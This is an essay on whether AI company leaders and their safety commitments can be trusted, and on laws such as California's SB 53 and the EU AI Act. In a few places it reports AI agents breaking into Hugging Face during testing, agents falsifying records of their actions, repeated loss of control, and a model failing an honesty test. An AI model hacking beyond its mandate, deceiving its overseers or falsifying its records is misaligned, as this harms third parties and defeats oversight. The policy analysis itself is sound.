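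Musk considers honesty the most important part of AI safety, so xAI should have been especially good at it. But xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though the model failed the company's own honesty test. Later models have done better. Musk's unusual theory of safety could excuse xAI for putting less effort into other precautions, but not for failing at honesty.

Fatalism fits some of what Musk says but little of what he has done. He asked for a pause in 2023 and supported a strict safety bill in 2024, which he would not have done if he thought the outcome was fixed. He also has ordinary commercial motives. He expects AI to bring in 99% of SpaceX's revenue in the coming years, according to Hong. Gizmodo, citing The Information, reported that he told Cursor's staff that Grok was behind and desperately needed to catch up.

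### Does the danger grow when someone else is ahead?

At the trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer, William Savitt, implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever somebody else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Savitt was working for Musk's opponent, but the dates give his claim some support, because a company that is behind gains the most when the leading companies slow down. Musk signed the 2023 letter about two weeks after registering xAI, when OpenAI was far ahead. In September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, a few weeks after telling staff that Grok was behind.

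Musk also seems to apply a different standard to himself. He sued OpenAI for betraying its nonprofit purpose, yet when a lawyer asked why his own AI company was not a charity, he answered, "For profit companies can be socially beneficial", according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. SecurityWeek reported that Altman has accused him of trying to hobble OpenAI to help his own company. The best evidence in Musk's favor is his support for SB 1047, which would probably have covered xAI too.

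Sacrifices are a better test of sincerity than dates, because a company can issue insincere warnings without giving anything up. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract and delayed a model. OpenAI stopped training and held back a release. No comparable sacrifice by xAI or Google has become public. These sacrifices count against the simplest version of the marketing explanation, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, though a company might also make a sacrifice because the reputation it earns is worth more. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but less important to him than commercial success, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". That seems fair so far, since Anthropic has accepted delays of weeks and given up contracts, but has not made a sacrifice that would lose it its place among the leading AI companies.

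### How much each leader decides

The same failure is stronger evidence of a leader's priorities when he controls his company. Musk controls SpaceX and appears to value control highly. Altman testified that Musk had once sought a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Altman is hostile to Musk, but his account is consistent with how Musk runs his other companies. Competition might force Musk to train models quickly, but it does not prevent him from publishing xAI's thresholds or appointing someone who can delay a launch. His failure to take these easy steps is fairly good evidence of his priorities.

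Altman answers to OpenAI's board, which dismissed him in November 2023. He returned within five days, after nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave. This suggests that the board has less power over him than its legal rights imply, and that he depends on employees and investors who want the company to grow. They might not have fought so hard for him if he had slowed it down. He told *Fortune* that OpenAI had put up with its complicated structure so that it could make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

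Amodei has more freedom than the heads of most listed companies, because the founders' special share and the trust leave outside investors little say. Investor pressure is therefore a weaker excuse for him than it first appears, although he still has to persuade his co-founders and keep his staff.

Hassabis has the least freedom. In 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its models for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, had organised a petition against the deal that more than 250 colleagues signed. Turner says he wrote to Hassabis, who told him to send his proposal to two policy staff, and that they did not deal with it before Google signed. Turner then resigned. Hassabis maintained that "nothing's changed about our principles", although he had helped write the announcement that dropped Google's ban on AI for weapons.

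In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that he could have accepted Google's chief executive overruling Hassabis, but not Hassabis denying that anything had changed. The case shows how hard it is to judge Hassabis from outside, because when Google lacks a precaution, he may have opposed it, asked for it and been overruled, or never asked. When xAI lacks one, Musk has either decided against it or not thought it important enough to order.

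### What nobody can know about sincerity

Karpf believes Amodei means what he says but that the same "cannot be said" of Altman or Musk. Other people who have followed the three men just as closely disagree, and no public evidence can settle the question. A leader who is terrified of AI and considers himself its safest builder would warn the public, keep building and ask for rules that bind his competitors, and so would a leader who is not worried at all and wants to win.

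The leaders may not fully understand their own motives either. Someone who has spent ten years and many billions of dollars on a technology has a strong incentive to believe that the world needs them to keep building it, and can believe this sincerely.

Private records would be better evidence of leaders' sincerity than further essays, because they show what people said when they had no audience. The trial produced some, but it also showed how much outsiders still have to take a leader's word. Savitt, for example, asked Musk whether anyone else had claimed that his meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. Sincerity would matter most if a company's tests gave an alarming result that only its leaders and a few employees had seen. Outsiders would not know there was anything to act on, so they could not compare the leaders' conduct with their warnings.

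## What voluntary commitments achieve and what law adds

Outsiders can check whether a company kept a promise without knowing whether its leader is sincere. Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check so far of the 2023 White House commitments, scoring all 16 signatories. xAI was not a signatory.

### How the White House promises fared

The researchers took the wording of their 30 yes-or-no questions from the promises. For the promise to protect model weights, they asked whether a company described how it secures the weights, whether it had a programme to detect thieves among its own staff, and whether it limited access to people who needed it.

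Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the promises caused many of the disagreements.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 35% |
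| Sharing information on risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 34% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 64% |
| Research on harms to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 55% |
| All 30 questions | 83% | 80% | 77% | 53% |

The 17% average for protecting weights comes from the paper's summary. The results section gives 23%, apparently because the researchers gave the software company Palantir a zero when calculating the first figure and full marks when calculating the second. Either way, most companies had published nothing that earned a point.

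Companies did best on the promises that were easiest to keep. All 16 had reported what their models can do, which also promotes the models. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many of those make no such content and earned the points automatically. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority or resources, and even OpenAI, which had the highest overall score, missed that point.

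A company that scored zero may have kept its promise without disclosing what it did, since only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies have the best excuse for withholding details about security, because those details would help attackers. But at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three questions about model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

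The scores can also be too generous, because companies got credit for a constructive step even if they contradicted it elsewhere. Meta earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

It is also unclear how much the promises changed the companies' behaviour. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the first group's practices already matched the promises more closely.

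These scores predate Grok 4, the weakened pause pledges and all of the companies' current flagship models, so some answers would be different now. For example, Google scored zero for sharing information with government because only OpenAI and Anthropic then had agreements with the US government's AI testing institute. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind and xAI have since made such agreements, which let the institute assess their models before release.

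Nobody appears to have repeated the exercise. The closest successor is the Future of Life Institute's index, which covers much more than the White House commitments and ranks the same three companies highest.

Wang and colleagues made three recommendations for future commitments:

- They should be precise, with a specific goal and a description of the evidence that would show a company had met it.
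- They should fit the company. Some signatories promised to protect model weights although they mostly do not develop models.
- The public should be able to verify them. For example, each company could report after six months on what it had done about each promise.

xAI's honesty limit for Grok met the first and third recommendations fairly well, since it was a number that anyone could compare with a model card. It was also very loose. Precise wording makes a promise easier to check but does not make it demanding.

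### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried something similar after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. At the end of the decade, their American trade association required its members to follow a code of good practice called Responsible Care. The code had no outside inspections and no real penalties for members who ignored it.

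In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the emissions of members and non-members. They found no evidence that the programme had sped up its members' progress. Members improved more slowly than non-members, perhaps because a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

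Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's own safety body, averaged 74% on the White House promises, while the other signatories averaged 41%. That looks better than Responsible Care, but the comparison is imperfect because the AI scores count published documents, whereas King and Lenox measured pollution. They could measure it because American law already required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they had joined the programme. AI has had no equivalent public record. A law that only required companies to report the same facts in the same way would therefore make their voluntary promises much easier to judge.

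### California's SB 53

California's law is partly an attempt to do that. In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature noted that the major developers had already made it industry practice to publish safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. The best thing voluntary commitments have achieved may be that the companies wrote documents legislators could then make binding.

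The main duties apply to developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under this definition, the company no longer decides what counts as a frontier model, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-4.1 without a card. Since January 2026 a large developer has had to:

- publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including thresholds, security and internal use, and comply with it;
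- publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results no later than the release of each new frontier model;
- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury.

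The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

A violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. Late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to another analysis by the committee.

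$1 million is very little for a frontier company. Anthropic pays SpaceX that much about every 35 minutes to rent the Colossus data centre. A court's finding that a company had broken its own safety rules would probably hurt the company more, because customers and investors would read the finding.

SB 53's bigger weakness is that it sets no minimum standard. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from a group that campaigns for stronger AI rules, pointed out that a company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. Even a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a model it is already selling has no duty under SB 53 to reduce that risk.

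Of the two companies invented at the start of this comparison, Birch promised eight weeks of outside testing and did six, but it found and fixed a dangerous fault. Alder promised only to publish a card, and it released a model that it knew could help beginners grow a virus. If both were large developers in California, Birch would have broken the law by failing to comply with its framework. Alder would have had to publish its card on release day instead of 59 days later, but it could still have sold the model.

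SB 53's defenders would answer that the law is meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that regulating too early may entrench bad policy, but waiting too long may leave people exposed. California therefore let companies design their own precautions and required them to disclose the evidence, so that the state could use it to write better rules. This is reasonable as long as the state receives that evidence.

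### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Legislators elsewhere have added some of what California left out.

| Law | What it adds to a voluntary promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Penalties for breaking the company's own framework | No minimum standard and no compulsory audit |
| RAISE Act, New York | Incident reports within 72 hours | Legislators removed compulsory audits from the final text |
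| SB 315, Illinois | A yearly audit by an outsider | Audits do not begin until 2028 |
| AI Act, European Union | Government power to inspect models, restrict their sale and impose large fines | It may not cover tests that a company runs before release |

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December. According to ARI, the original bill required reasonable safeguards and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. That would have stopped Alder. The signed version is closer to SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027. Hochul's office said the maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS found that the act lacks the whistleblower protections common in similar laws.

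Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits. An auditor could have checked whether xAI applied its honesty threshold before releasing Grok Code Fast 1, so the check would not have depended on a watchdog noticing a number in a model card. But an audit of whether a company followed its own rules does not show that those rules are good enough.

The EU's law is much stronger than the other three. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. CSIS notes that it also covers a wider range of harms than the American states' laws do, including disruption of infrastructure and violations of people's rights. California's law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

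Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, which could change a decision about a release.

The US government still relies mostly on voluntary promises. After Anthropic revealed how well its Mythos model could hack, the White House briefly considered requiring a review of models before release. But the order it issued in June, according to CSIS, only invited companies to give the government early access to their models.

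### The first tests of enforcement

California's safety law did not require the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face to be reported, although a safety law might be expected to cover this kind of event. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the state's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

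This is because SB 53 defines losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Hundreds of agents can break into another company, and the developer need not tell the state as long as nobody gets hurt and the damage stays below the catastrophic level.

One clause might still have applied. It covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking rather than their honesty, and METR later found that some of them had falsified records of their actions, a finding it published after the hearing. The emergency office has nevertheless maintained that the law does not cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

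State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the earlier, stricter SB 1047, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

It is also hard to tell whether companies are obeying the current law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Only the attorney general can take such a claim to court under SB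 53, and public reports up to early December mention no penalty under the law.

California sued OpenAI in November under laws older than SB 53. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's statutes on unfair competition and public nuisance. These statutes let a judge order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53's section on safety frameworks provides only for fines.

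The suit also treats the public as entitled to rely on OpenAI's voluntary statements. The state alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. OpenAI objects to the suit. If the state's argument succeeds, a company's public safety promises could carry legal weight even where no AI law applies.

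According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The METR investigators whom OpenAI invited had studied one set of events and agreed not to assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate. OpenAI cannot set such limits on a subpoena, but it can resist one. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company had so far supplied mainly public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

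Europe may provide the first real test of a law written for AI. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents' break-ins. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research. If they are right, the Act would apply fully only once a model goes on sale, and it might not cover the tests in which these incidents all happened.

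State lawmakers who sponsored frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California say AI is likely to advance faster than governments can act. On September 3, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they asked AI companies to agree among themselves on a slower pace, with independent verification. They said they did not see such an agreement as a substitute for law. The four leaders endorsed a slower pace nine days later.

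### xAI before and after the law

xAI is a useful test of what SB 53 changed, because it had promised less than its competitors and had broken some of those promises. Its December 2025 framework is dated two days before the law took effect. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company states that the document complies with the new law.

The law clearly affected xAI's policy. The August version focused on requests that could lead to more than a hundred deaths. The December version adopts the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The promise to review catastrophic risks before using a model extensively inside the company also matches a topic the law lists.

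But much of the wording in xAI's framework commits the company to very little. The framework lists four steps that xAI "may" take in response to an imminent threat, such as losing control of a model: notifying the authorities, cutting off users, shutting the system down and reviewing what went wrong. SB 53 requires xAI to notify the authorities within 24 hours if a critical safety incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, whatever the framework contains.

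The same document includes a training data disclosure made under another California law, which xAI was challenging in court. Most of the disclosure is too general to be useful, such as the statement that the company trained its models on trillions to tens of trillions of tokens (fragments of text). But it gives the approximate date when xAI began training each model, from which outsiders can tell that the company's first draft framework did not cover Grok 3 or Grok 4.

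The Information reported xAI's breach with Grok Code Fast 1 in the same week that Governor Newsom signed SB 53, and suggested xAI should take note of the new law. A similar release in 2026 could in principle have cost the company $1 million, if the model was large enough to count as a frontier model. But xAI kept its exception for releases whose benefits outweigh the risks. Its lawyers would probably have relied on that exception, and the attorney general would have had to persuade a court that it did not apply.

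xAI's conduct has improved in one respect that the law directly addresses. The wait for a model card fell from six weeks for Grok 4 to six days for Grok 4.5 and none for Grok 4.6. Six days is still too late under SB 53 unless xAI had published the required summaries somewhere else by launch, which the law allows.

California's law is a plausible reason xAI became more careful about paperwork, because timely reporting is one of the few things the law explicitly requires. But xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU code, its parent company sold shares to the public in June, and it had just been through the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. Any of these could also have made it more careful.

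### Do companies promise less when promises bind them?

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own rules, but lets it choose them, gives the company's lawyers a reason to remove specific commitments. The company could be sued for breaking the commitment "We will not release a model that lies on half of these questions", but almost certainly not over "We consider honesty when making release decisions".

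xAI provides the best evidence that this happens. In June 2026, less than six months after SB 53 took effect, it removed both numerical thresholds from its public framework. The change looks material, so xAI had to publish a justification within 30 days, but the law doesn't give anyone the power to reject a bad one.

However, the numbers may remain in the private version of the framework that the EU code allows. The promise could then be just as strict in the EU but much vaguer in California.

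In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 began to apply, Anthropic dropped its pause pledge and turned its most demanding precautions into recommendations for the whole industry. This makes it easier for Anthropic to meet its legal duty to follow its own framework, because a recommendation to others is hard to breach. But the law probably did not drive such a large decision, since Anthropic had supported SB 53 and gave other reasons for the change, and the maximum fine is only $1 million.

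The timing of the other retreats is evidence against blaming the law. Google loosened its pledge in February 2025 and OpenAI in April, months before Newsom signed SB 53. Companies were evidently willing to promise less even when breaking a promise carried no legal penalty. xAI also kept both its numbers when it rewrote its framework in December 2025 to comply with the law.

Companies have also made new promises since January. Anthropic let in outside evaluators and announced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in its research. It made both promises in public announcements, so it can drop them more easily than a clause in its framework. SB 53 still forbids it from misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

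Evidence from four companies over less than a year is too limited to show whether the law has made developers' promises vaguer, and no published study appears to have tested this. A researcher could count the specific, checkable promises in each developer's framework before and after January 2026, then compare companies above the $500 million revenue threshold with those below it. If the count fell only at the larger companies, the law would be a likely cause.

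A minimum standard would reduce the problem, because a company could not avoid it by putting less in its framework. ARI also wants a federal agency to be able to turn the industry's best practices into requirements. Audits could help if auditors had to report when a framework was too vague to check.

A smaller change would be to amend SB 53 so that companies must give notice 30 days before weakening a safeguard, which would let outsiders object while there was still time to fix the problem. Under the present law, a company can weaken a safeguard, release a model under the weaker rule and publish its justification up to 30 days after the change. When Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it disclosed this voluntarily, but the present law would have let it wait until three weeks after the release.
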